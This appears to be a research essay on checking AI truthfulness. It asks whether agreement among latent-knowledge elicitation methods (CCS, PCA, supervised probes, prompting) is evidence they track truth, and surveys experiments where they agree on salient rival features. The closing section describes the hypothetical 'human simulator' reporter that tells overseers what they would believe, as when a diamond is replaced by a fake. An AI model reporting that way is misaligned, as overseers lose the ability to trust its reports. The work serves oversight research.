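According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly if everything else is equal. Suppose an experimenter has a "true" verdict from one probe. If the thesis is right, a second "true" verdict from a different, equally good method would add more support than one from the same probe on a reworded question. Bayesian philosophers have built models to test the thesis, and whether it holds in them depends on how an unreliable source behaves.

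Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, found that one instrument can sometimes provide more support than several independent ones. In their model, a source is perfect with probability ρ. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth is. Two positive reports from the same source have a likelihood ratio of

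(ρ + (1 − ρ)a²) / ((1 − ρ)a²)

and two positive reports from separate sources have a ratio of

[(ρ + (1 − ρ)a) / ((1 − ρ)a)]²

If ρ and a are both 0.2, two positive reports give a ratio of 7.25 when they come from one source and 5.06 when they come from two. A randomiser that gives a positive report one time in five would rarely give two in a row, so a second positive report from the same source is good evidence that the source is reliable. The single source gives the higher ratio whenever (1 − ρ)(1 − a) is more than a half.

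Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as randomisers. In Claveau's model, an unreliable source has a fixed bias and always gives the same report, so a second report from it adds nothing. Separate sources are always better than a single one. With the same numbers as before, the ratio is 2.25 for one source and still 5.06 for two separate sources.

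A failed probe is better described as having a fixed bias than as making random errors. A probe is a fixed formula, so if it tracks a character's opinion instead of the truth, it will probably give the same wrong verdict each time the experimenter rewords the question without changing the opinion. Consistent results across repeated measurements are therefore poor evidence that the probe works.

*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, distinguishes two kinds of variety. Sources have reliability independence if the reasons one might fail are not reasons another might fail. They have testable aspect independence if they test different consequences of the hypothesis. For instance, if a model takes cats to be mammals, it may answer "yes" when asked whether they are, its activations may lie on the "true" side of a probe, and steering towards truth may make "yes" more probable.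 These are different aspects, and any of them could be absent even if the hypothesis is true.

In Claveau and Grenier's model, support for a hypothesis is always stronger when the sources' reliability is fully independent than when it is fully shared. Testing more of the hypothesis's consequences, however, can weaken the support. In one example, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and each of its consequences occurs 33% of the time if it is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A single source, which has a 75% chance of being reliable, tests for these consequences. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. A second positive report about the same consequence leaves it at 79%, but one about a different consequence lowers it to 67%. The two consequences would seldom occur together even if the hypothesis were true, so a biased source becomes the more likely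 explanation. The probability that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 8% to 39% after the first report, and to 67% after the report about a different consequence.

This matters for latent knowledge because a model may encode a fact without expressing it in every way an experimenter can measure. If that is common, positive results from every measurement made with the same prompts may be a sign that something in the prompts is producing them. Claveau and Grenier find that variety helps in most of the cases their model covers, and recommend keeping the thesis as a rule of thumb.

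They and Claveau also found cases in which making two sources' reliability slightly more independent weakens the support. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, traced these cases to the formula for partial independence, which gives some combinations of events a negative probability. Landes replaced it with a linear formula between full dependence and full independence, and the counterexamples in Claveau's model disappeared. The fall from 79% to 67% involves no partial independence, so it does not depend on the original formula.

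In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes discuss their model, which allows for random error and partial bias. In this model, separate sources are better than repeated use of one source when a reliable source has a higher likelihood ratio than a biased one, however probable bias is. Elicitation methods will usually meet this condition. Suppose a method is right 80% of the time when it works, but has a 10% chance of tracking a rival feature that makes it return "true" 90% of the time regardless of the facts. Its likelihood ratio is 4 when it works and 1 when it fails. Two "true" verdicts from this method have a combined ratio of 5.6 if rewording the question gives it a fresh chance of random error. Two "true" verdicts from separate methods of this kind that fail independently have a combined ratio of 9. Exceptions require a biased source to be better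 evidence than a reliable one, and Osimani and Landes conclude that the variety of evidence thesis holds in most realistic cases.

So there is a good case for using several methods if they fail for separate reasons. But these models assume a degree of independence, and an experimenter still has to find out whether two methods have it.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong thing to look for. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water and first supposed that the motion was peculiar to that plant's pollen, which had an unusual size and shape. He then saw the same motion in other pollens and later in powdered minerals. Seeing it in minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause. The physicist Perrin used these observations and later experiments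 to argue that the motion came from within the fluid.

These experiments persuaded scientists although they were very similar. Many of them used the same fluid and the same way of suspending the particles, so a fault in one was likely to be a fault in another. Their results were not conditionally independent either. If a vital force had been responsible, seeing the motion in one kind of pollen would have made it much more probable in the next. Schupbach argues that each new experiment was valuable because it could rule out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. To do this, the new experiment has to be very likely to give the same result if the favoured hypothesis is true, and very unlikely to if the rival is true.

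Let H be the favoured hypothesis, H′ an incompatible rival and C all other possibilities. E is the agreement so far and R is the event that the new method agrees too. If H makes R nearly certain and H′ makes it nearly impossible, Schupbach's result amounts to

P(H | E and R) ≈ P(H | E) / [P(H | E) + P(C | E) × P(R | C and E)]

The rival no longer appears in the formula. How much H gains depends largely on how probable the rival was before the new result.

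Suppose two methods agree, and an experimenter thinks there is a 60% chance that they track truth, a 30% chance that they track a character's opinion and a 10% chance that they track something else. A third method would agree if the first two track truth and disagree if they track the opinion. If they track something else, it has a 50% chance of agreeing. When it agrees, the probability that the methods track truth rises to 92%. If the third method would also have agreed when the first two track the opinion, the probability rises only to 63%.

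By this standard, a second method may add little evidence even if it differs greatly from the first. PCA is a different algorithm from CCS, but both look for a feature that distinguishes the two halves of a contrast pair, so a feature other than truth that does this can produce both results. Running CCS again after removing a character's opinion from the prompt may add a lot, even though the algorithm is the same, because it can rule out that the opinion produced the first result. Several experiments with language models use this idea.

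Stegenga and Menon agree with Schupbach that probabilistic independence does not provide everything people hope to gain from agreement, but they maintain that their conditions still guarantee some gain. Schupbach's examples don't refute that, though they do show that agreement can be valuable without conditional independence. This helps with elicitation, because experimenters can ask whether a method would rule out a particular rival even when they cannot measure the method's errors. But they have to think of the rival first. In the formula, C covers everything they have not thought of, and a new method may not make those possibilities any less likely.

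### What each pair of methods shares

All the elicitation methods use the same model, and therefore the same training data. This is acceptable in itself, because they are supposed to measure that model. If the model takes a falsehood to be true, working methods should all classify it as true. But the methods could also agree because they all pick up the same other feature instead of what the model takes to be true.

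The table lists the other inputs that pairs of methods may have in common. Most of them depend on choices by the experimenter.

| Pair | Prompts | Contrast pairs | Layer | Labels | Choice of sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS and PCA | Same | Same | Usually the same | Neither uses them to find a direction | Often made with the same labels |
| Supervised probe and CCS | Often the same | Shared if the probe trains on them | Often the same | Only the probe trains on them | Shared if the probe's labels also set the sign of CCS |
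| Supervised probe and behavioural answer | Same test question, but training statements can differ | Not needed | The answer depends on the layer that the probe reads | Only the probe uses them | The answer needs none |
| CCS and behavioural answer | Often the same question | Only CCS uses them | The answer depends on the layer that CCS reads | Neither needs them, except to set the sign of CCS | Shared if the answers set the sign of CCS |
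| Supervised probe and steering along its direction | Can differ | Shared if the probe trained on them | Usually the same | Same | Same |
| Behavioural answer and steered answer | Same | Not needed | Same network, apart from the push | Only through the steering direction | Only through the steering direction |

CCS and PCA are the least independent pair of methods for finding a direction, since they differ only in what they do with the same normalised activations. A supervised probe and steering along that probe's direction are also closely related. Steering can show that the direction affects the output, but if the probe learned a rival feature from its labels, steering will act on that same feature. The choice of sign is a single decision that determines every verdict. If an experimenter uses one set of mistaken labels to set the sign for both CCS and PCA, both may return the opposite of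 the truth on most questions.

The model's own answer and a supervised probe trained on unrelated subjects with differently worded prompts are probably the closest to an independent pair. They need not share labels, contrast pairs or a choice of sign. But the model computes its answer from the activations that the probe reads, and the people who wrote the labels may hold the same misconceptions as the people who wrote the model's training text. CCS and a probe trained on other data are another reasonable pair, provided that the experimenter sets the sign of CCS separately. However, both methods assume that truth corresponds to a direction in the activations, and they are often applied to the same layer.

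Reading activations instead of words does not necessarily make errors less related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with pairs of different models. They used 15 models and five datasets, and measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

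p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If one method accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share accepted by both would be 0.5% if their errors were independent and 2.3% if their errors had a correlation of 0.28.

Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' text outputs to accept as many claims as supervised probes did. On average, two models' outputs then both accepted 13.3% of false claims, while two models' probes both accepted 9.1%. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were slightly more correlated than the outputs' errors (0.28 compared with 0.25).

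They also looked for shared errors without using labels, by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their verdicts are consistent. Probes trained on both claims in each pair often made this second kind of error. CCS trains for consistency between opposite answers, so a lack of contradictions would be weak evidence that its verdicts are right.

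### Correlated errors among different models

Researchers have measured dependence most extensively among separate language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

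Question difficulty may not fully explain why judges make the same errors. The most accurate judges that Hossain and colleagues studied shared many errors, and on one dataset the correlation between their errors barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467, when the researchers adjusted for how hard weaker judges found each item. Choosing more varied models can have little practical effect. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

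Consensus can still be useful. Liu used one model to generate twelve solutions to each of 30 competition problems. The model's most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems, while the answer favoured by a panel of models from different developers was right on 56.7%, the best possible result with those solutions.

These results carry over only partly to several methods applied to one model. Two models that give the same wrong answer have both made an error about the world, but two elicitation methods that return the same wrong answer may both have correctly identified what the model takes to be true. The correlations between models therefore don't measure how often elicitation methods misread a model together. That could happen more often than we would expect from those correlations, because the methods all have access to the same rival features in the same network. Consensus is also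 less useful here, because a panel of models can correct one member's false belief, while additional methods for reading one model can at best correct errors in the reading.

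## Why unsupervised methods agree on the most salient feature

CCS and PCA search a model's activations without labels, so nothing in the procedure specifies that the feature they find should be truth. Both tend to find the most salient feature, the one that stands out most in the differences between the two halves of a contrast pair. If that feature is a stray word or a character's opinion, the two methods can agree closely and both be wrong about which statements are true. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers added a competing feature to the prompts and checked whether the methods found that feature instead of truth.

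### Any yes-or-no feature can minimise the CCS loss

The case for CCS assumes that few features other than truth can satisfy its loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible value. Let h be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question. It could be whether the question contains the letter k. Define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the score p⁺ = h and the "No" text the score p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency and confidence terms are then

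[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

[min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The second line holds because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe's output is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h. "Are cats mammals?" contains no k, so this probe would output "no" with complete confidence and the lowest possible loss.

A second theorem shows that for any probe, including one that tracks truth, and any way of sorting the questions into "yes" and "no", another probe sorts them that way with exactly the same loss. Wherever the original verdict differs from the desired one, the new probe replaces both scores with one minus their value. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the verdict from 0.85 to 0.15. The consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, because it is smaller when scores are low, so Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that squares the smallest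 of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In this example, that gives 0.1² before and after.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A real CCS probe is a weighted sum of activations, so it may be unable to compute an arbitrary feature. This limit matters little on the training questions, because a linear probe with more dimensions than texts can fit almost any labelling. On new questions, however, the probe can only track a feature that the activations represent. Which feature it tracks depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues see no robust argument that these will favour truth. Their proofs therefore remove a reason to trust CCS but do not show that it fails in practice.

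### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment used IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Each contrast pair consisted of two copies of the same review, one followed by "positive" and the other by "negative". They then added an irrelevant word to the end of both texts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. They fed the texts to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also applied PCA and k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into clusters.

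PCA, k-means and CCS all classified the reviews well until "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the end of each one, when their accuracy fell to 50%. PCA and k-means then sorted the reviews largely by which word they ended in, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so perfectly. A supervised probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones, so the model's activations still contained the right answer. PCA and k-means therefore agreed on most of the reviews, although each was right only half the time.

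Some readers objected that this result should be impossible for CCS. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" would give them the same score. The loss would be high because the two scores would not add up to one.

The explanation is that a probe can respond to a combination of the extra word and the answer. Suppose that the activations along one direction have these values:

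| Answer in the text | Text ends in "Banana" | Text ends in "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | +1 | −1 |
| "negative" | −1 | +1 |

The two texts about any one review now have opposite values, as CCS requires. Subtracting the "negative" value from the "positive" one gives +2 for every "Banana" review and −2 for every "Shed" review, so PCA can use this direction too. Normalisation does not remove the direction, because the mean it subtracts from the "positive" texts is zero, with half of them at +1 and half at −1. The probe in the first theorem has the same structure.

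This explanation requires the model to represent the combination as its own direction. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) describe the mechanism in general terms in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* and cite evidence from Samuel Marks that models do represent such combinations, even of unrelated features.

The extra word was not always the most salient feature. When Chinchilla had to choose which of two topics fitted an encyclopaedia extract from the DBpedia dataset, the correct choice was the most salient difference and the extra word was the second most salient. PCA and k-means classified the topic well, while CCS found the topic from some starting points and the word from others. With T5-11B, an older model, all the unsupervised methods performed at about chance on the same task, although a supervised probe could solve it. The extra word caused less trouble with a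 version of T5 trained to follow instructions, but some CCS probes still learned it.

### A character's opinion

Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything as crude as "Banana" and "Shed", so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her opinion of the review, which was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted her stated opinion accurately but failed to predict the actual sentiment. This time the CCS probes did not split into two groups. The results were similar for other datasets and for T5-11B. For the instruction-trained T5, the researchers had to state Alice's view five times to get a clear effect.

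Farquhar and colleagues warn that the methods may not have been tracking an opinion. Each text gives Alice's view as "positive" or "negative" and also proposes one of those words as the answer. A probe that only checked whether the two words matched would give the same verdicts. Whether they match also flips between the two halves of a pair, just as truth does. So the experiment shows that the methods failed together, but not which feature they tracked.

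A third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's view of each item unstated. The prompt showed her choosing topics for a few texts. She chose correctly except when a text was about a company, which she mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. The model then saw a new text, which was about a company half the time. The researchers set each method's sign using only the texts on other topics, so a method that followed Alice would be wrong about companies. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on the other texts. PCA and k-means remained accurate on both kinds of text.

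In this case, disagreement between CCS and PCA, or between one CCS probe and another, would have revealed that something was wrong. But plots of Chinchilla's activations showed four distinct clusters, which a method could have divided by either the correct answer or Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider PCA and k-means sensitive to the change too, even though their accuracy did not fall. The instruction-trained T5 did not show the effect, and its probes were accurate throughout. Probes for T5-11B mostly learned whether a text was about a company, whatever the prompt said about Alice.

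Laurito and colleagues repeated several of these experiments with newer models and generally found weaker effects. With Mistral-7B, few CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, although most identified the true sentiment no better than chance. Probes on other models often followed her opinion, but less often than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The company result did not replicate in any of three models.

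CCS and PCA can also both do badly when nobody has deliberately added a competing feature. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims that included many popular misconceptions. With a plain prompt, CCS and PCA were both 66% accurate. When the researchers added instructions to read the claims literally and avoid common myths, CCS rose to 73% and PCA to 79%. When they also attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", CCS rose to 76% and PCA stayed at 79%. A supervised probe was 81% accurate with all three prompts. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Chinchilla. A poorly worded prompt can therefore make both methods less accurate, and we can't tell from their agreement that another prompt would have worked better.

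### Why CCS and PCA agree

Farquhar and colleagues also measured agreement directly. For each combination of model and dataset, they compared how often CCS and PCA gave the same output with the rate expected from two independent methods of the same accuracy. CCS and PCA agreed more often than expected in every case. They therefore share more errors than independent methods would, so the second premise of the argument from agreement fails for this pair.

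They take the result as a sign that the consistency loss has little effect, since they argue that PCA ignores consistency entirely. They follow the researcher Scott Emmons, who noticed that PCA had been nearly as accurate as CCS in the original experiments and concluded that the contrast pairs accounted for most of CCS's accuracy. They also suggest that if methods with such different motivations behave alike, future unsupervised methods may have the same weaknesses.

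However, PCA does not really ignore consistency. Let X and Y be the values of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction, after normalisation has set the average of each to zero. As Laurito and colleagues show, the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA chooses the direction with the greatest variance, so it rewards both of the properties that CCS rewards. The agreement between the two methods is therefore only weak evidence that consistency is useless.

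Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, separated the two parts of the CCS loss. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-7B, from 30 random starting points, with either the full loss or one term alone. The average accuracies were:

| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
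| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDb reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence term seems to do more than rule out a probe that gives every text a score of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tried to rule out such probes in other ways, by fixing the length of w and removing directions along which the data did not vary. Even with both changes, probes trained for consistency alone were only 58% to 74% accurate.

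The confidence term also pulls CCS towards directions of high variance, because a probe with a fixed length can produce extreme scores only along a direction in which the activations are widely spread. On the film reviews, probes trained for confidence alone had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance, while those trained for consistency alone had almost no component along the directions of highest variance. The confidence term is therefore a major reason why CCS resembles PCA and can pick out a salient feature other than truth.

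Consistency can still make a difference. In the same study, Schouten and Bloem compared CCS with PCA at two points in each text, the answer and the full stop after it. At the answer, both methods were at least 98% accurate on statements about cities. At the full stop, CCS was still 98% accurate but PCA fell to 51%. Also at the full stop, CCS and PCA were 93% and 53% accurate on the Amazon reviews, and 92% and 56% on the comparisons. Two methods with accuracies of 98% and 51% can agree on at most 53% of statements. An experimenter without labels would see the disagreement but could not tell which method to believe.

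Schouten and Bloem suggest looking for directions that are consistent relative to how much the activations vary along them. This turns the search into a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. Their method matched CCS on the city statements, with 99% accuracy at the full stop. The solution also includes numbers that show whether the contrast pairs isolate a single feature. The pairs did not isolate one on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. On SNLI, a test of how two sentences relate logically, CCS had averaged 71% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across random starts. Checking whether a dataset isolates a single feature requires no labels, but that feature may be the wrong one.

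### Twenty perpendicular probes

CCS's agreement with other methods would be stronger evidence that they work if CCS reliably found the one direction that represented truth. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested whether it does. The experiments used GPT-J and UnifiedQA (a version of T5 trained to answer questions) and included only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate.

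Untrained probes with random weights reached an average accuracy of 75% on some of the easier datasets. Part of this accuracy came from using labels to choose each probe's sign, but the result suggests that the correct answer, or something closely correlated with it, was so salient that many directions reflected it. Two methods can therefore agree well above chance on such datasets even if neither has found a special direction. Burns, the lead author of the original CCS paper, replied that improving from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well with most models and datasets.

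Roger then trained twenty CCS probes one after another, requiring each probe's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. With UnifiedQA, accuracy was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second, and it declined only slightly over the whole series. Roger concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions and that picking out the model's beliefs might be hard.

Probes with perpendicular directions do not necessarily provide independent evidence, even though no probe uses the direction that another reads. Suppose that the activations have twenty dimensions, and that every true statement has the value +1 in each of them and every false statement −1. Twenty probes that each read a different dimension would be perpendicular to one another but would always classify statements the same way. If the values reflected a character's opinion instead of truth, all twenty would be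 wrong about the same statements.

Burns made a related point in defence of CCS. Two well-separated clusters can be divided in many ways, so the twenty probes may all be detecting one feature. Another of Roger's experiments supports this reading. Removing the single direction from the average false statement to the average true one reduced both CCS and supervised probes to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that the data effectively contained only one truth-like feature. Comparing the twenty probes' answers to individual questions would help to settle whether they detect the same feature, but Roger's results concern their accuracies.

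Other findings also support CCS. One probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes trained on each, so CCS was not just finding a different feature peculiar to each dataset. It also found similar directions from different starting points. Roger considers even a cosine of 0.4 large in these models, whose activations have 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in such spaces typically have a cosine of about 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. But as Roger notes, the common feature may still not be what the model believes. Another feature that is equally salient in every dataset would produce the same stability, and repeated runs of CCS all use the same method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

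CCS also may not succeed for the reason its designers gave. On questions outside the training set, its loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives every text a score of 0.4. The probes often scored both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, which the consistency term should prevent. They were still accurate because they tended to be more confident about the right answer than about the wrong one.

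### Removing the salient feature

Laurito and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by removing salient features other than truth before the search. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the activations in each contrast pair. Averaging cancels anything that reverses between the halves, including truth, and keeps whatever they share. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages. In the first experiment, it should put the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another. Finally, the method normalises the two kinds of answer separately within each group.

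In the numerical example above, "positive" texts in the "Banana" group all have the value +1, so subtracting the group's average leaves zero. The same happens to the other three combinations, and the distracting direction disappears. The difference between correct and incorrect texts remains because each group contains both positive and negative reviews, so about half of its "positive" texts are correct.

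The accuracies for Mistral-7B were:

| Planted feature | Method | Standard normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

In the random-word experiment, removing one feature improved both methods by at least 24 points, which is strong evidence that the feature had caused both failures. By Schupbach's standard, agreement between CCS and PCA is also stronger evidence after this removal than before it. Researchers can remove a rival feature this way without knowing what it is, but only if it divides the pairs into visible groups.

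However, cluster normalisation barely changed the accuracies under the three prompts about popular misconceptions, and Laurito and colleagues say that it cannot separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Canavan and colleagues later tried it on mathematical problems whose prompts included a professor's opinion, and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA.

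### Stress tests with other methods

The earlier experiments leave open whether salience misleads only methods that search contrast pairs without labels. Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, including prompting and probes trained on easy labelled data, on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions.

Bootstrapped few-shot prompting, one of the prompting methods, uses the model's own answers as examples. The experimenter asks the model to label some items, then puts those labelled items into a new prompt and asks it to label others. The second set of answers can supply examples for a third round. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version that also made the labels logically consistent closed 83% to 100% of the gap between giving no examples and giving many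 correctly labelled ones. But the datasets were roughly balanced and had no feature more salient than the correct answer. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such techniques may fail where salient human beliefs are wrong.

In the first of the new tests, the model compared a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. Canavan and colleagues made one solution stand out by having a professor in the prompt endorse its answer, altering its punctuation (for example, by adding exclamation marks), or putting it in the past or future tense. They picked that solution at random, so the cues were unrelated to which solution was right. The professor's endorsement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with altered punctuation and within 2 points with altered tense. The researchers suggest that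 the endorsement lowered accuracy the most because it was the most salient cue to the model.

A second test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each had a label for factual correctness and one for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method matched political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better than correctness. The failures included the model's own answers and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, which have no political content.

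The pattern was similar for online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

These results show the same problem in methods that have little in common with CCS. Canavan and colleagues compared each method with the labels and not with the other methods, so the results don't show how often two methods made the same mistake. But an experimenter who saw several methods classify the political statements similarly would have had good reason to suspect that they were all detecting politics.

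Two further tests examined unbalanced training data, which ordinary benchmarks avoid. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions to mathematical problems than when trained on a balanced set, but training only on incorrect solutions did not cause this drop. A more realistic task required the methods to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe. The probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, but no other method exceeded 0.75. Performance was low even with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to salient features such as the length of the answer.

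The last test mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but all of the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. CCS tended to separate mathematics from politics, while bootstrapped prompting came to classify every liberal opinion as correct. So methods that each find a salient feature may still disagree, because the features that are salient may differ between methods.

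### Ensembles of probes

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, the right one may still be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined either 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble. Some ensembles used random directions, and others used the leading PCA directions, along which the data varied most.

A probe's sign is arbitrary, so simply adding up the scores would let probes that detect the same feature cancel each other out. Consensus weighting avoids this without labels:

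1. Use one probe to label the training examples.
2. Compare its labels with those of the ensemble built so far.
3. If they agree on more than half of the examples, add the probe with a weight of +1. Otherwise, add it with a weight of −1, which reverses its scores.
4. Repeat with the next probe, and classify new items by the weighted sum of all the scores.

Suppose the ensemble labels five examples true, true, false, false and true, and a new probe labels them false, false, true, false and false. They agree on one of the five, so the new probe gets a weight of −1. Its reversed labels then match the ensemble on four.

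This rule makes every probe agree with the existing ensemble on at least half of the training examples, whatever the probe detects, so the resulting consensus is not evidence that the probes have found the truth. The rule also gives each probe the same weight apart from its sign, so directions along which the data varies more have more influence on the total. Canavan and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving every probe's scores the same variance, but that made performance worse when a professor endorsed one of the solutions.

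An alternative uses labels from an easy task to choose the weights. The researchers measured each probe's AUROC on comparisons of numbers and gave much larger weights to probes that scored higher. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 received about 55 times the weight of one at chance. This helps only if the probes that do well on easy questions also track truth on hard questions.

The ensembles of PCA probes did best on the political statements, where they were the only methods that followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning. A vote among all the methods would probably have favoured political leaning. On the online comments, however, the PCA ensembles failed along with most other methods, and bootstrapped prompting was the exception. An experimenter without labels could not have known which dissenting method to trust.

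## Supervised probes and the labels they inherit

When methods disagree, an experimenter who can't tell which to trust might turn to a supervised probe, which is trained on correct answers. Because it is fitted to labels, it should not track an irrelevant word merely because the word stands out. If CCS or the model's own answer agrees with the probe, the agreement seems to be evidence that they also track the truth.

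Labels exist only for questions that people can check. On those questions, the truth is usually also what informed people believe and what they expect a model to say. A probe that matches every label may be tracking any of these, and they can differ on questions nobody can check. More labels of the same kind don't help distinguish them. Suppose an experimenter thinks there is an 80% chance that a probe tracks truth and a 20% chance that it tracks human belief. Both hypotheses predict that the probe will match the labels on checkable questions, so a thousand matches would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

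Labels on one subject also don't determine what a probe will track on another, as Canavan and colleagues' number-trained probe showed on the political statements.

### The human simulator

In the diamond vault example, Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a part called the reporter to the AI system, which answers questions using the system's internal computations. People train the reporter on plans simple enough for them to follow. This training could produce a direct translator, which translates the system's internal representation of what is happening into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted pictures to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

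If a thief walks out with the diamond in view of the camera, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator still answers that it is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is there. The training examples include no such cases, because the people who label them would not notice the swap. Training therefore does not favour the direct translator, and mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 2% of the examples, a perfect direct translator contradicts those labels, while a perfect human simulator contradicts none.

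Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject one as soon as they can describe a plausible way for it to fail. The human simulator is one such failure, but they do not predict that training will produce it.

The reporter is a neural network, but a simple probe could play the same part if the activations contained a direction for what people would believe. Representing this would help a language model to predict human writing. Suppose that the thief has left a perfect fake and the question is "Is the diamond in the vault?" Three methods could all go wrong as follows:

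1. The experimenter trains a supervised probe on cases that people can check. A direction for human belief fits these labels as well as a truth direction would. The probe then gives "Yes" a score of 0.95 for the vault with the fake.
2. The experimenter applies the CCS loss. People who believe that the diamond is there also reject the claim that it isn't, so the same direction gives "No" a score of 0.05. The loss is (0.95 − 0.95)² + 0.05², or 0.0025. A probe that tracked the truth would give scores of 0.05 and 0.95, and its loss would be exactly the same.
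3. The experimenter asks the model questions with known answers and finds its replies accurate. If training rewarded answers that people believed, the model will also answer "yes" about the fake.

All three methods return "yes", although the system has represented the theft. Each has also passed its usual check (accuracy on labelled cases, a low loss or honest replies to easy questions). The third premise of the argument from agreement fails here, because human belief is enough to make the methods agree.

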